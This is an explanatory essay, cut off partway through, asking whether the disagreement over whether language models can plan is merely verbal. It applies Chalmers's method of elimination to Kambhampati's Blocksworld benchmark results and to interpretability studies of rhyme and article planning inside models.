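# Is the Dispute over Whether Language Models Can Plan Merely Verbal?

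## Planning, language models and merely verbal disputes

Researchers in artificial intelligence use "planning" to mean finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a stated goal. Programs that do this have existed for decades, and an international competition has compared them since 1998. In the early 2020s researchers began giving the same kind of problem to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they have published contradictory answers about whether these models can plan.

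*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models cannot plan by themselves, and *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* repeated that verdict in its title later that year. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared newer models with recent winners of the planning competition and found the best model slightly ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of a model made by their employer, Anthropic, as it wrote verse. They concluded that it often plans its rhymes, because candidates for the last word of a line were already active in the network before the line began.

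Part of the conflict arises because the two groups' claims concern models from different periods. Kambhampati and colleagues tested GPT-4o and other models from 2024 or earlier. Corrêa and colleagues accept that models of that period failed; their claim concerns later ones. But the disagreement continues over the newest models. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a leading sceptic, grants that these models can get things right. His working hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), is still that they do something closer to pattern matching than to reasoning.

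People who accept the same results and still give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question may be using a word in two ways. Philosophers call a dispute merely verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only over how to use a word, and nothing important depends on the word. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right thing to do is to declare it over.

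### A planning problem and its solution

Blocksworld is the standard small example of a planning problem. Some blocks stand on a table, and a hand can hold one block at a time. In the version that *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes, the hand may lift a block only if it is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it, and may set it on another block only if that block is also clear. The four possible actions are picking a block up from the table, putting it down on the table, unstacking it from another block, and stacking it on another block.

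A simple planning problem involves three blocks, A, B and C. At the start, C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the hand that moves them is empty. This is a *state*, a complete description of the situation at one moment. The *goal* is a condition on states, in this case that A is on B and B is on C. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds.

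Working on the two halves of the goal separately fails. Someone who begins with "A on B" moves C to the table and sets A on B, and then cannot lift B, because A is on top of it. Someone who begins with "B on C" can do that at once, since both blocks are clear, and thereby buries A under the other two. Either way the builder has to undo the first half to get the second. The order that works takes six actions:

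| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | C on A; A and B on the table; hand empty |
| 1 | unstack C from A | A and B on the table; hand holds C |
| 2 | put C down | A, B and C on the table; hand empty |
| 3 | pick up B | A and C on the table; hand holds B |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table; hand empty |
| 5 | pick up A | B on C; C on the table; hand holds A |
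| 6 | stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on the table; hand empty |

No shorter plan exists, because every block has to move at least once and each move takes two actions. The plan is easy to check by going down the table line by line, confirming that the rules allow each action and that the goal holds at the end.

Finding a plan takes more work, and the general method is *search*. From the starting state, the rules allow two actions, picking up B and unstacking C. Each leads to a new state with its own allowed actions, and a program that follows every branch and records the states it has visited will eventually reach the goal. This is trivial with three blocks, which have only 22 possible states. The hand is empty in 13 of them and holds a block in the other 9. Ten blocks allow nearly 59 million arrangements with the hand empty. The largest Blocksworld problems that Corrêa and colleagues set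 had 477 blocks.

A *classical planner* is a program that finds plans by searching through the states that allowed actions can reach. Practical planners avoid following every branch by using heuristics, which are estimates of how far a state is from the goal, to decide which branch to try next. They also use landmarks, which are conditions that every plan must bring about at some point, such as "nothing on A" in the example. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning about single steps (whether the rules allow an action and what it would change) from reasoning about the whole space of states (whether any sequence of actions leads from one state to another). They note that modern planners combine the two in a single search procedure.

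A planner has no information about blocks until someone supplies a description, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The domain file defines the types of object, the relations that can hold among them and the available actions, and the task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. Part of the starting state above would read `(on c a)`, `(ontable a)`, `(ontable b)`, `(handempty)`. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a prompt that gives a model a four-block problem in this form. A classical planner uses only the logical relations between the symbols, so it would solve the same problems if someone replaced "on" and "clear" with random strings throughout both files.

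Classical planners usually have two guarantees, and later arguments depend on both. A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Completeness assumes unlimited time and memory. When Corrêa and colleagues gave their planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem, the strongest left 126 of 360 problems unsolved. Language models have neither guarantee, so the same team checked every plan a model produced with a separate validation program and discarded those that failed.

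### How a language model produces text

A *language model* is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Its input and output are made up of *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Each run of the network, called a *forward pass*, takes the text so far and produces the next token, which is added to the text before the next pass begins.

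A *reasoning model* is a language model further trained to write a long intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before its answer. According to Quanta Magazine, the technique began in 2022 as a way of prompting models, which did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when users showed them worked examples or just asked them to think step by step. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first model trained to write out such steps automatically. Researchers dispute whether a trace describes how the model arrived at its answer, and using the word "reasoning" in both terms does not settle the question.

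Little in this design corresponds to the parts of a classical planner. A language model on its own has no built-in list of visited states and no component that checks whether the rules permit an action. If it does anything similar, it does so either inside the forward pass, in the numbers the network computes, or in the trace, where each token can build on earlier ones. Lindsey and colleagues likewise distinguish steps inside the forward pass, which they describe as happening in the model's head, from the thinking out loud of a chain of thought. Their finding about rhymes concerns the forward pass. Corrêa and colleagues obtained their long valid plans from models that write traces, and they scored the finished plans.

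So the two optimistic findings concern different processes and different products. For Corrêa and colleagues, a plan is a list of actions that a validator accepts. The planned rhyme is a single word that influences the words leading up to it, and the example contains no list of actions or formal rules. Both teams use the word "plan" correctly.

### When a dispute is verbal

The best-known example of a verbal dispute comes from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907), and David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts from it. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves with him, keeping the trunk between them and its belly towards him. Does the man go round the squirrel? James replied that it depends on what one means. The man does go round the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its right, behind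 it and at its left. Once someone draws this distinction, there is nothing left to argue about, because everyone already knew where the man and the squirrel were.

Chalmers roughly defines a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and their dispute arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. "In virtue of" has to mean more than "as a result of". If two people fell out over the meaning of a word and then contradicted each other on everything out of dislike, their later disputes would result from the disagreement about the word but would not be verbal.

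On a simpler definition, a dispute is verbal when each side defines the word differently and would accept the other's claim if it adopted the other's definition. Chalmers treats this as a useful sign of a verbal dispute but not a requirement, because many words have no clear definition. In *Moby Dick*, the narrator, Ishmael, insists against the naturalist Linnaeus that the whale is a fish. The two could agree on all the facts about whales, such as their lungs and warm blood, and differ only over whether to group animals by their superficial qualities or by their biology, though neither could say exactly what "fish" means. "Planning" may well be such a word. The cases a researcher accepts and rejects can show her standard for it, even if she has never written it down.

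A difference in usage does not by itself make a dispute merely verbal. Two neighbours may draw the line for "a hot day" at slightly different temperatures and also disagree about what the thermometer showed yesterday, so agreeing on the line would not end their argument. Chalmers separates *wholly* verbal disputes, which arise entirely from a disagreement about meaning, from *partly* verbal ones, which arise partly from that and partly from a disagreement about the facts. He suspects that a great many philosophical disputes are partly verbal. Agreement can be verbal too, when two people assent to the same sentence only because they understand it differently. This could happen among researchers who all say that models plan.

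Chalmers reserves "merely verbal" for verbal disputes in which nothing crucial to the subject depends on how people use the word. Other verbal disputes do matter, as when a court has to decide whether a killing counts as "murder". Chalmers notes that some people use "merely verbal" for any wholly verbal dispute. The narrower reading is the one that matters for planning.

Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. If two people agree about the animal's movements but disagree over whether "the man goes round the squirrel", their dispute is verbal. If they agree that he went round some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute over the same sentence is factual. Chalmers gives the more serious example of the debate over whether free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix all later ones. J. J. C. Smart said that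 it is and Derk Pereboom said that it is not, but on Chalmers's reading they may have agreed about how much moral responsibility determinism leaves us, and differed only over whether that much deserves the name "free will". P. F. Strawson and his son Galen took the same opposing sides, but they probably did disagree about moral responsibility itself. Similarly, the question "Can language models plan?" could be verbal between one sceptic and one optimist and factual between two others.

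Eli Hirsch defines verbal disputes differently. As Dahlberg (2016) summarizes his view in *Diagnosing Verbal Disputes*, a dispute is verbal when the most charitable interpretation has each side speaking the truth in its own language. Hirsch tests this by imagining each party in a community where everybody talks as that party does, and asking whether the two would then grant that both speak truly. Chalmers thinks the test misses some cases. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false that she believed. One says she lied, having wrongly assumed that "lie" covers every false statement, and would take it back after a moment's thought. The two disagree only over a word, but imagining them in such communities need not change what the word means when either uses it, so Hirsch's test appears to count the dispute as substantive. Such cases matter to a theory of meaning but make little difference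 to the argument about planning. There, a verbal dispute would probably arise because two groups have different standards for the same word, and both accounts classify that kind of dispute the same way.

### The method of elimination

People are often bad at saying what they mean by a word, which makes it hard to establish by direct inspection that they mean different things. Chalmers therefore recommends a test that does not require it, the *method of elimination*. To apply it to a dispute over a sentence that contains a suspect word:

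1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary about which the parties still disagree, where this disagreement is not itself verbal and is part of the original dispute.
3. If such a sentence turns up, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a real dispute close by. If none does, it was wholly verbal, with one kind of exception.

People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can still disagree without using the word "murderer", for example about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so their dispute has factual content. But if people disagree about whether Pluto is a planet and then stop using the word "planet", it is hard to find anything about Pluto that they still disagree about.

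The second step needs care, because any two people disagree about something, and not every disagreement between them is part of the dispute. Chalmers's working rule is that the new disagreement is part of the old one if settling it, in either direction, would lead reasonable parties to settle the old one the same way. He excludes disagreements that bear on the original only through the disputed word. For example, two people might disagree over whether astronomers should use their terms in whatever way best serves science. Settling that might settle what they say about Pluto, but only because it would settle how to use "planet". The ban on the disputed word should also cover its undisputed synonyms and cognates, so that someone who may not say "plan" may not say "planner" either. If the replacement sentence contains another suspect word, one repeats the procedure on that word.

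For disputes about what something is, a special case of the method, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit, is often quicker. When two parties disagree about what X is, they stop using the word "X" and call their two candidates X₁ and X₂. For example, one person may say that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They would call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. If they then disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, their dispute is real and is now stated more clearly. If instead they agree that freedom₁ brings a diluted kind of responsibility and that freedom₂ would be worth more, and they also agree on every other question they can think of, their dispute was verbal. To the objection that it is still an open question which of the two is *really* freedom, Chalmers replies that once the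 parties agree on all the properties of both, the only question left is how people use or ought to use the word. They can leave that question alone unless usage is what they care about.

The exception is what he calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only predicate were "tall", speakers who disagreed about who is tall could not restate their disagreement after a ban on that word, even though it could be real. A few English terms may work like this. Two people might agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour but disagree about whether it is conscious, and they could not state the difference without "conscious" or its relatives. Chalmers holds that their dispute has reached bedrock, a concept so basic that no more basic terms can clarify it, and he does not conclude that they have nothing to disagree about. He suggests "ought" and "exist" as other candidates.

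Few words are bedrock, meaning so basic that a dispute involving them cannot be restated without them, and "plan" does not look like one of them. Without the word, people can still discuss states and actions, whether a sequence of actions reaches a goal, which problems a system gets right and what happens inside it along the way. Someone who believed that only a conscious being can plan would reach a bedrock word, "conscious". But the researchers who say that language models cannot plan base their case on what happens when a model has to produce a plan that will execute without errors.

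## The sceptics' view: a planner must work out correct plans for unfamiliar problems

In *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024), a set of slides for a talk, Kambhampati asked why so many papers claimed that language models can plan when his laboratory's tests showed otherwise. He answered that people misunderstand what planning involves, so he traces the disagreement partly to the meaning of the word "planning".

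Kambhampati and colleagues divide solving a planning problem into two parts. The first is knowing the available actions, what each requires and changes, and the usual ways to combine them. The second is assembling that knowledge into a sequence that will execute without errors, which means dealing with steps that interfere with each other. The three-block problem in the previous section is hard only because of the second part, since the two halves of its goal interfere. Planning researchers call it the Sussman anomaly, and Kambhampati's slides mention that language models failed it.

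Sceptics think language models are good at recalling the steps a task usually involves, and that people mistake this for planning. A model can write a convincing wedding plan because its training text is full of wedding advice. Nobody follows such a plan line by line, so any conflicts between its steps go unnoticed. Kambhampati and colleagues examined several papers that credit models with planning, and concluded that these either used tasks whose steps hardly interfere with one another or relied on a person to correct the plan through repeated prompting. They also distinguish planning from acting, since a model that calls other software is taking actions, but that doesn't guarantee the actions will achieve the goal.

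### What the sceptics require

The sceptics' own papers use a modest definition of planning. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses the field's ordinary definition, which a system satisfies if it produces valid plans for stated goals. This is the *result criterion*. If the sceptics asked for nothing else, a high enough score would end the argument.

They do ask for more, mostly in passing, while arguing about results. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, says that he is not interested in whether models can "fake reasoning" by giving correct answers from memory. He wants to know whether they can do "principled reasoning". Three further requirements appear in his group's texts:

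- **The generality criterion:** a system plans only if it does so on unfamiliar problems, whatever their names and size. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* comes closest to stating it, in a remark that reasoning "should be robust to name change". The idea is older than language models. Drew McDermott introduced problems with disguised names into the planning competition in 1998, to check that the competing programs did not depend on a particular subject matter.
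- **The comparison criterion:** a system plans only if it weighs alternative courses of action before choosing. The sceptics' own word is "search". When GPT-4 did better than earlier models, Kambhampati asked whether it was retrieving better or "actually doing/searching for plans", as if these were the only possibilities.
- **The guarantee criterion:** a system plans only if its plans come with assurance that they are correct. Kambhampati writes that finding an approximate shortcut is not reasoning unless one can also establish from first principles that the hunch is right.

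Generality is the only criterion that the group both used as a standard and measured directly. The group uses search mainly to explain why models fail. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* attributes invalid plans partly to models' lack of combinatorial search, so if models stopped producing invalid plans, there would be no failure left to explain. A sceptic could still insist that planning is search by definition, but the definition in *PlanBench* does not mention search.

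The guarantee criterion is hard to accept as a definition of planning, because many people would fail it. The same team gave 50 volunteers one Blocksworld problem each, and 39 of them (78%) produced a valid plan. The researchers took this as evidence that people find such planning easy, so they cannot have thought that every planner must be reliably right. The criterion makes more sense as a requirement for systems that people depend on. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* presents it that way, warning against using a general reasoning system in safety-critical settings while it confidently makes incorrect plans. Someone who believes that models do plan could agree with that warning.

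### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's name for what language models do instead of planning is *approximate retrieval*. He draws the following picture:

1. A database stores records and returns an exact copy of the one it finds. A language model has no index of its training texts and cannot look one up.
2. Given a prompt, the model reconstructs a likely continuation one word at a time, from patterns in those texts.
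3. The continuation may mix pieces from many sources and match none of them. Kambhampati attributes both the apparent creativity of language models and their false statements to this mixing.
4. If the prompt resembles problems that people have often solved in writing, the likely continuation is often a correct solution. The web contains facts and also the conclusions that people have drawn from them, and a model that reproduces such a conclusion can look as if it had worked it out.
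5. No step in this process checks the finished text against the rules of the problem.

He compares this to the old interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidates to hear it may have had to work out the answer, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has read a list of interview questions.

Retrieval in this sense also includes statistical shortcuts. Kambhampati's slides give the example of satisfiability problems, which ask whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Among randomly generated problems of one standard type, the answer changes sharply from nearly always yes to nearly always no as the number of conditions per variable rises. A program trained on a huge number of these problems could get most of them right by computing that ratio, without looking for an assignment. Kambhampati thinks it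 would learn to use the ratio more easily than it would learn the procedure that solves the problems.

If he is right, the names in a problem should matter a great deal to a language model and its difficulty much less. The second prediction is the basis of an argument about how the models are designed. A language model takes the same time to compute each token, however hard the question is. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest asking a model whether a given theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. No program can settle every question of this type, yet the model answers yes or no in the usual time. They conclude that such a system cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own.

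This argument is strong against a model that answers in one word. It is weaker against a model that writes a long trace first, since the number of tokens can grow with the difficulty of the problem even if the time per token stays fixed. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply in a footnote, saying that a request to write out steps changes the original prompt. Their answer applies better when a user asks a model to show its work than when a reasoning model varies the length of its trace on its own.

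### PlanBench and the GPT-4 tests

PlanBench is a collection of about 26,250 prompts that tests eight abilities. Two involve producing a plan, either any valid plan or an optimal one. The others are related skills, such as predicting the result of a series of actions or revising a plan after something unexpected happens. A program generates random problems and turns them into English with fixed templates. It then converts the model's answers back into formal notation, and a validator checks them. This avoids relying on a human judge, who might accept a plan because it seems plausible.

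The sceptics retested each new generation of models on one small part of the collection, 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. An early version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reported that two versions of GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM produced valid plans only about 3% of the time. The later version added GPT-4, which solved 206 of the 600 problems with one worked example in the prompt and 210 without. Kambhampati rounds this result to 30%. GPT-4 did worse when the team gave it the problems in PDDL, solving 75 with an example and 106 without. It also did worse in Logistics, where trucks move packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities, solving 28 of 200 problems with an example and 15 without.

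The team then marked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans more leniently to find out what was going wrong. In the most lenient marking, they ignored every action's preconditions and anything an action made false, so no step could interfere with another. A plan could then fail only by leaving out an action that the goal needed, yet about 39% still failed. So GPT-4 had trouble with more than interference between steps, which is the part of planning that the sceptics say language models can't handle.

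### Changing the names

To test whether GPT-4 relied on familiar words, the team produced an *obfuscated task*, which has the same logical structure under different names. In "Mystery Blocksworld", picking up a block became "attack", unstacking became "feast", and an empty hand became "harmony". A second version used random strings of letters and digits. With no example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 1 of the 600 problems with misleading words and none with random strings. With one worked example, it solved 26 and 12. In a preliminary study that Kambhampati reports in his slides, all five participants, who were offered a $15 bonus for success, solved a Mystery Blocksworld problem.

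The fall from 210 to 1 shows that GPT-4 depended on the names. The team went further and concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching. GPT-4 may instead have reasoned about blocks to some extent but failed to see that "feast" and "harmony" described the same situation. The sceptics later tested something close to this by adding a key to the prompt that translated every strange term back into blocks and hands. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reports that GPT-4 then solved 10%. If the vocabulary had been the only obstacle, the key should have brought the score near 35%. This makes the sceptics' reading more plausible, though GPT-4 could also have made errors while translating back and forth.

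### Fine-tuning as memorization

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their solutions, separate from the 600 test problems. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of the 600, about 20%, and the team concluded that fine-tuning has a limited effect.

*Unlocking Large Language Model's Planning Capabilities with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning* (2024) reports much better results with fine-tuned models. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 90.6% of the Valmeekam group's problems and Llama-3-8b solved 84.3%, compared with 78% for the human volunteers. The paper presents this as a challenge to the idea that language models are inherently weak at planning.

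Kambhampati had already discounted such a result in 2023, in a column for Communications of the ACM that became his essay. He allowed that more data and effort might improve the scores, but he wrote that fine-tuning only converts planning into retrieval from memory, so success afterwards would not prove that models can plan. In his slides, he parodies the method as having a classical planner solve a trillion Blocksworld problems, fine-tuning GPT-4 on the solutions, and letting it guess the answer to the next one.

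The 2024 result therefore refutes the claim that fine-tuning hardly helps, but not Kambhampati's interpretation of it. That interpretation can still be tested. A model that has stored patterns from small problems should do badly on larger ones or under new names, and a model that has learned a general procedure should not. The slides describe an extreme case of success without generality, in which the group gave a model two worked examples and asked it to build towers in alphabetical order or take a tower apart, with up to 15 blocks. The model got 12 of 12 and 59 of 60 right. Kambhampati was not surprised, since these tasks only require extending a simple pattern.

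### The test of o1

OpenAI released preview versions of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. About a week later, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati published their test of it, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, where "LRM" stands for large reasoning model. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 600, with no worked example in the prompt. Among the models without built-in traces, Llama 3.1 405B did best on ordinary Blocksworld. Fast Downward is a classical planner.

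| System | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The sceptics' earlier results had suggested that language models would never do much with disguised problems, but o1-preview solved more than half of those disguised with misleading words. The researchers generated the random strings for this test in case the older disguise was in the training data, so o1-preview could not have memorized the 224 problems it solved in that form. The names still mattered a great deal, since o1-preview solved 98% of the same 600 problems with ordinary names and 37% with random strings.

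o1-preview also did worse on larger problems. It solved about 24% of 110 problems that had ordinary names, had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. The team then altered 100 small problems so that no plan could solve them, by adding demands such as C on D and D on C at the same time. The model recognized 27 of these as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and produced a full plan, necessarily wrong, for the other 54. It sometimes defended a wrong answer with an odd reading of the rules, for example that A counts as being on C when A is on B and B is on C.

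The researchers also looked for signs that o1-preview was searching. The number of hidden tokens it used on a Blocksworld problem did not track the number of states a search program would have to explore to solve it. This is weak evidence against search because, as the researchers noted, the preview version seemed to have a limit on its tokens.

They ended by asking that models also be measured on cost, efficiency and guarantees. One hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, against 40 seconds for o1-preview, and its answers were guaranteed to be correct. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a longer follow-up that added scheduling problems, again found large improvements, a high price and no guarantees. Kambhampati's slides and the position paper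 had already asked for guarantees before o1 came out, and had proposed that an external verifier supply them. This counts against the objection that the sceptics changed the test once a model began to pass it.

### Kambhampati in 2026

Since 2024, Kambhampati's account of reasoning models has moved back towards describing them as retrievers, while the models have improved. In the o1 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that o1 appeared fundamentally different from earlier models, which they called approximate retrievers, and seemed to have been trained to be an "approximate reasoner". They stressed that they were guessing at how it worked. In July 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that there is "no extra magic" in reasoning models and that they are language models with more specific training.

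"We are in wondrous times", he said, when the interviewer asked about an OpenAI model that had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, two months before. He explains such successes by comparing the trace, the model's working text, to the mumbling of a person trying to remember something. In his view, the trace adds words that make a good answer a more likely continuation, and it need not describe any steps that the model followed. He thinks mathematics and programming have seen rapid progress because computers can check the results, which gives developers a clear training signal and many examples of correct steps. A model can stitch such steps together, he argues, without having learned the general method. He expects it to fail on problems beyond a certain length, which he calls the inference horizon, and he accepts that newer models have pushed this horizon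 further out.

These remarks were about reasoning in general, but they extend to planning because Kambhampati and his co-authors have always treated planning as a kind of reasoning. He does not consider the matter closed. His account is currently hard to test against any single result, because a model that solves a longer problem than before may just have a longer horizon. It would become testable if he said in advance how long a problem, or what kind of unfamiliar problem, a model that relies on retrieval should be unable to solve.

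### Which claims a better score would refute

A better score on planning tests would refute some of the sceptics' claims, and in some cases has already done so:

- *Language models cannot produce executable plans by themselves.* The o1-preview result refutes this for small Blocksworld problems, and the 2025 comparison with classical planners extends the refutation to far larger ones.
- *Fine-tuning has little effect.* The 2024 fine-tuning results refute this.
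- *Models fail when the names change.* A model would have to do equally well with ordinary names and random strings. In 2024 o1-preview narrowed the gap but did not close it.
- *Models fail when problems get longer.* High scores on long problems would refute this. Classical planners also run out of time or memory on large enough problems, so the fair standard is how quickly performance falls off by comparison with theirs.

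Other claims would survive a better score:

- *Correct plans come from approximate retrieval.* Kambhampati's hypothesis allows for high scores on problems that resemble the training text. Testing it requires problems that clearly do not, or direct evidence about how the model arrives at its plans.
- *Models do not weigh alternatives.* A finished plan looks the same whether or not the system considered others.
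- *Models offer no guarantee.* A model that solved all 600 problems could still fail on the next one. Only a proof about the model itself, or a separate program that checks its plans, could provide the assurance.
- *A classical planner is cheaper for problems already written in PDDL.* This depends on prices and computing time, which a perfect accuracy score would leave unchanged.

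## The optimists' views: valid plans are enough, or words chosen ahead are enough

The researchers who say language models plan fall into two groups. One asks whether the finished plan works, and the other asks whether the model has settled on something it will write later. A model can pass either test and fail the other.

### A valid plan is a plan

Corrêa and colleagues apply the result criterion, which requires only valid plans. They found that the best language model solved slightly more problems than recent competition winners, and a model's score did not depend on how it arrived at a plan.

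The best argument for ignoring how a program finds its plans is that planning researchers have always ignored it. The planning competition compares programs by the problems they solve within fixed limits of time and memory, with extra credit in some events for short plans or quick answers. Some programs search forward from the starting state, while others translate the whole problem into a logical formula and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Nobody disqualifies a program for using an unusual method. Requiring a language model to show that it weighed alternatives before its valid plans count would hold it to a condition the other competitors never had to meet.

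The obvious counterexample to the result criterion is a table that stores a plan for every problem in a test. It would get full marks, but few people would say that it plans. A defender of the criterion can reply that the test is at fault, since the table would fail on new problems, and no one could store plans for all large Blocksworld problems because there are far too many arrangements. This is a good reply, but it requires the problems to be new, which brings the result criterion closer to the sceptics' generality criterion. How new the problems were to a given model is then a factual question.

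Counting solved problems also gives the same score, zero, to two kinds of failure. A sound classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing, while a language model may return a wrong plan that looks like its correct ones. The difference hardly matters to someone with a validator, since checking a plan is quick, but it matters a great deal to someone without one.

For a poem, the result criterion is too easily met to be informative. A couplet may rhyme because the writer chose the last word first, or because the writer found a rhyme on reaching the end of the line. To find out which of these a model does, researchers have to look inside it.

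### How Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyme

The second group applies the *look-ahead criterion*, under which a system plans if it represents something it will produce later and that representation shapes what it produces before then. The group's best-known evidence is a study of rhyme by Lindsey and colleagues, who examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They expected to find that the model chose each rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

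Most of a network's artificial neurons do several unrelated jobs, so their raw activity is hard to interpret. The team trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku's computation using 30 million *features*, units that often respond to one recognizable concept. Only a few features are active at a time, and the team could trace which active ones had strengthened which others. These traces describe the second network, so the team treated them as hypotheses about Haiku and tested them by changing Haiku's own activity.

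The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced an important part of what led to "rabbit" back to the line-break token, which comes before the second line. Features active at "it" had strengthened features for words with a similar ending sound, which in turn had strengthened features for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit".

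The team then intervened in several ways:

1. They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Haiku now wrote towards "habit" instead, in lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".
2. They repeated an intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a "green" feature that they had found in a different poem. It changed the last word only when they applied it at the line break.
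3. They asked what had produced "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features had strengthened features that come before comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line as well.
4. They inserted "rabbit" and "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 other poems. In 70% of cases Haiku ended its line with the inserted word.

In the last experiment, Haiku originally followed a first line about the silver moon and its gentle light with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. One of the lines the researchers show for the "rabbit" insertion ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

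Inserting a word shows that activity at the line break *can* control the next line, but not that Haiku would have used that position without intervention. Suppression is better evidence for that, since "rabbit" was already active and the line changed when the researchers removed it. But they reported suppression in detail for only one couplet.

They also acknowledged that their evidence is selective. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their tool missed the features or because Haiku doesn't always plan. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as proof that a mechanism exists. Those cases are enough to refute the claim that language models never choose a word ahead, but they don't show how often models do.

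### Two definitions of planning inside a network

Before the Haiku study, most researchers looked for planning with *probes*. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something, such as a word the model will write later, from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, that activity must contain the information in some form.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, think this is too weak to show planning. A probe could easily predict the later output of a model that always writes the same word, or one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and neither task needs a plan. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses. Ameisen is a co-author of the Haiku study, so the call for a stricter standard came partly from the team whose result had made the subject popular. An earlier version of the paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, calls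 its definition of planning "stringent". It requires a model to have an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning.* The representation causes the model to write that word or concept at least two tokens later.
- *Backward planning.* The same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned one fit.

The second condition is harder to meet. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This is only forward planning. The model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so representing "Austin" did not affect the choice of the word before it.

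Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the same idea into a procedure they could run over many prompts. They also break a model's activity into features, and they count the model as planning when a single feature passes two tests. To pass the first, *future-token encoding*, the feature must push the model's output towards a word that the model will write later. To pass the second, *precursor influence*, suppressing the feature early on must change the next token, change at least one token between that token and the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output.

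If a feature affects the word only at the moment of writing it, the team calls this improvisation. They give no verdict when the supposed goal already appears in the prompt, since the model may just be attending to it there, or when suppression turns the output into nonsense, since the suppression may have broken the model rather than removed its plan.

Nainani and colleagues' definition requires only that the words before the planned word change, while Hanna and Ameisen's requires that they lead up to it. A line that changes when researchers intervene, but is no better suited to its new ending, could therefore pass the precursor test without meeting the condition for backward planning.

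### "An accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of backward planning. To complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", a writer has to choose the article before writing the noun, but the right article depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen gave sentences like this to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training and the usual measure of its size.

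All five models were good at producing "a", the more common article. Only the largest reliably produced "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model, the researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the article and strengthened other features that favour "an".

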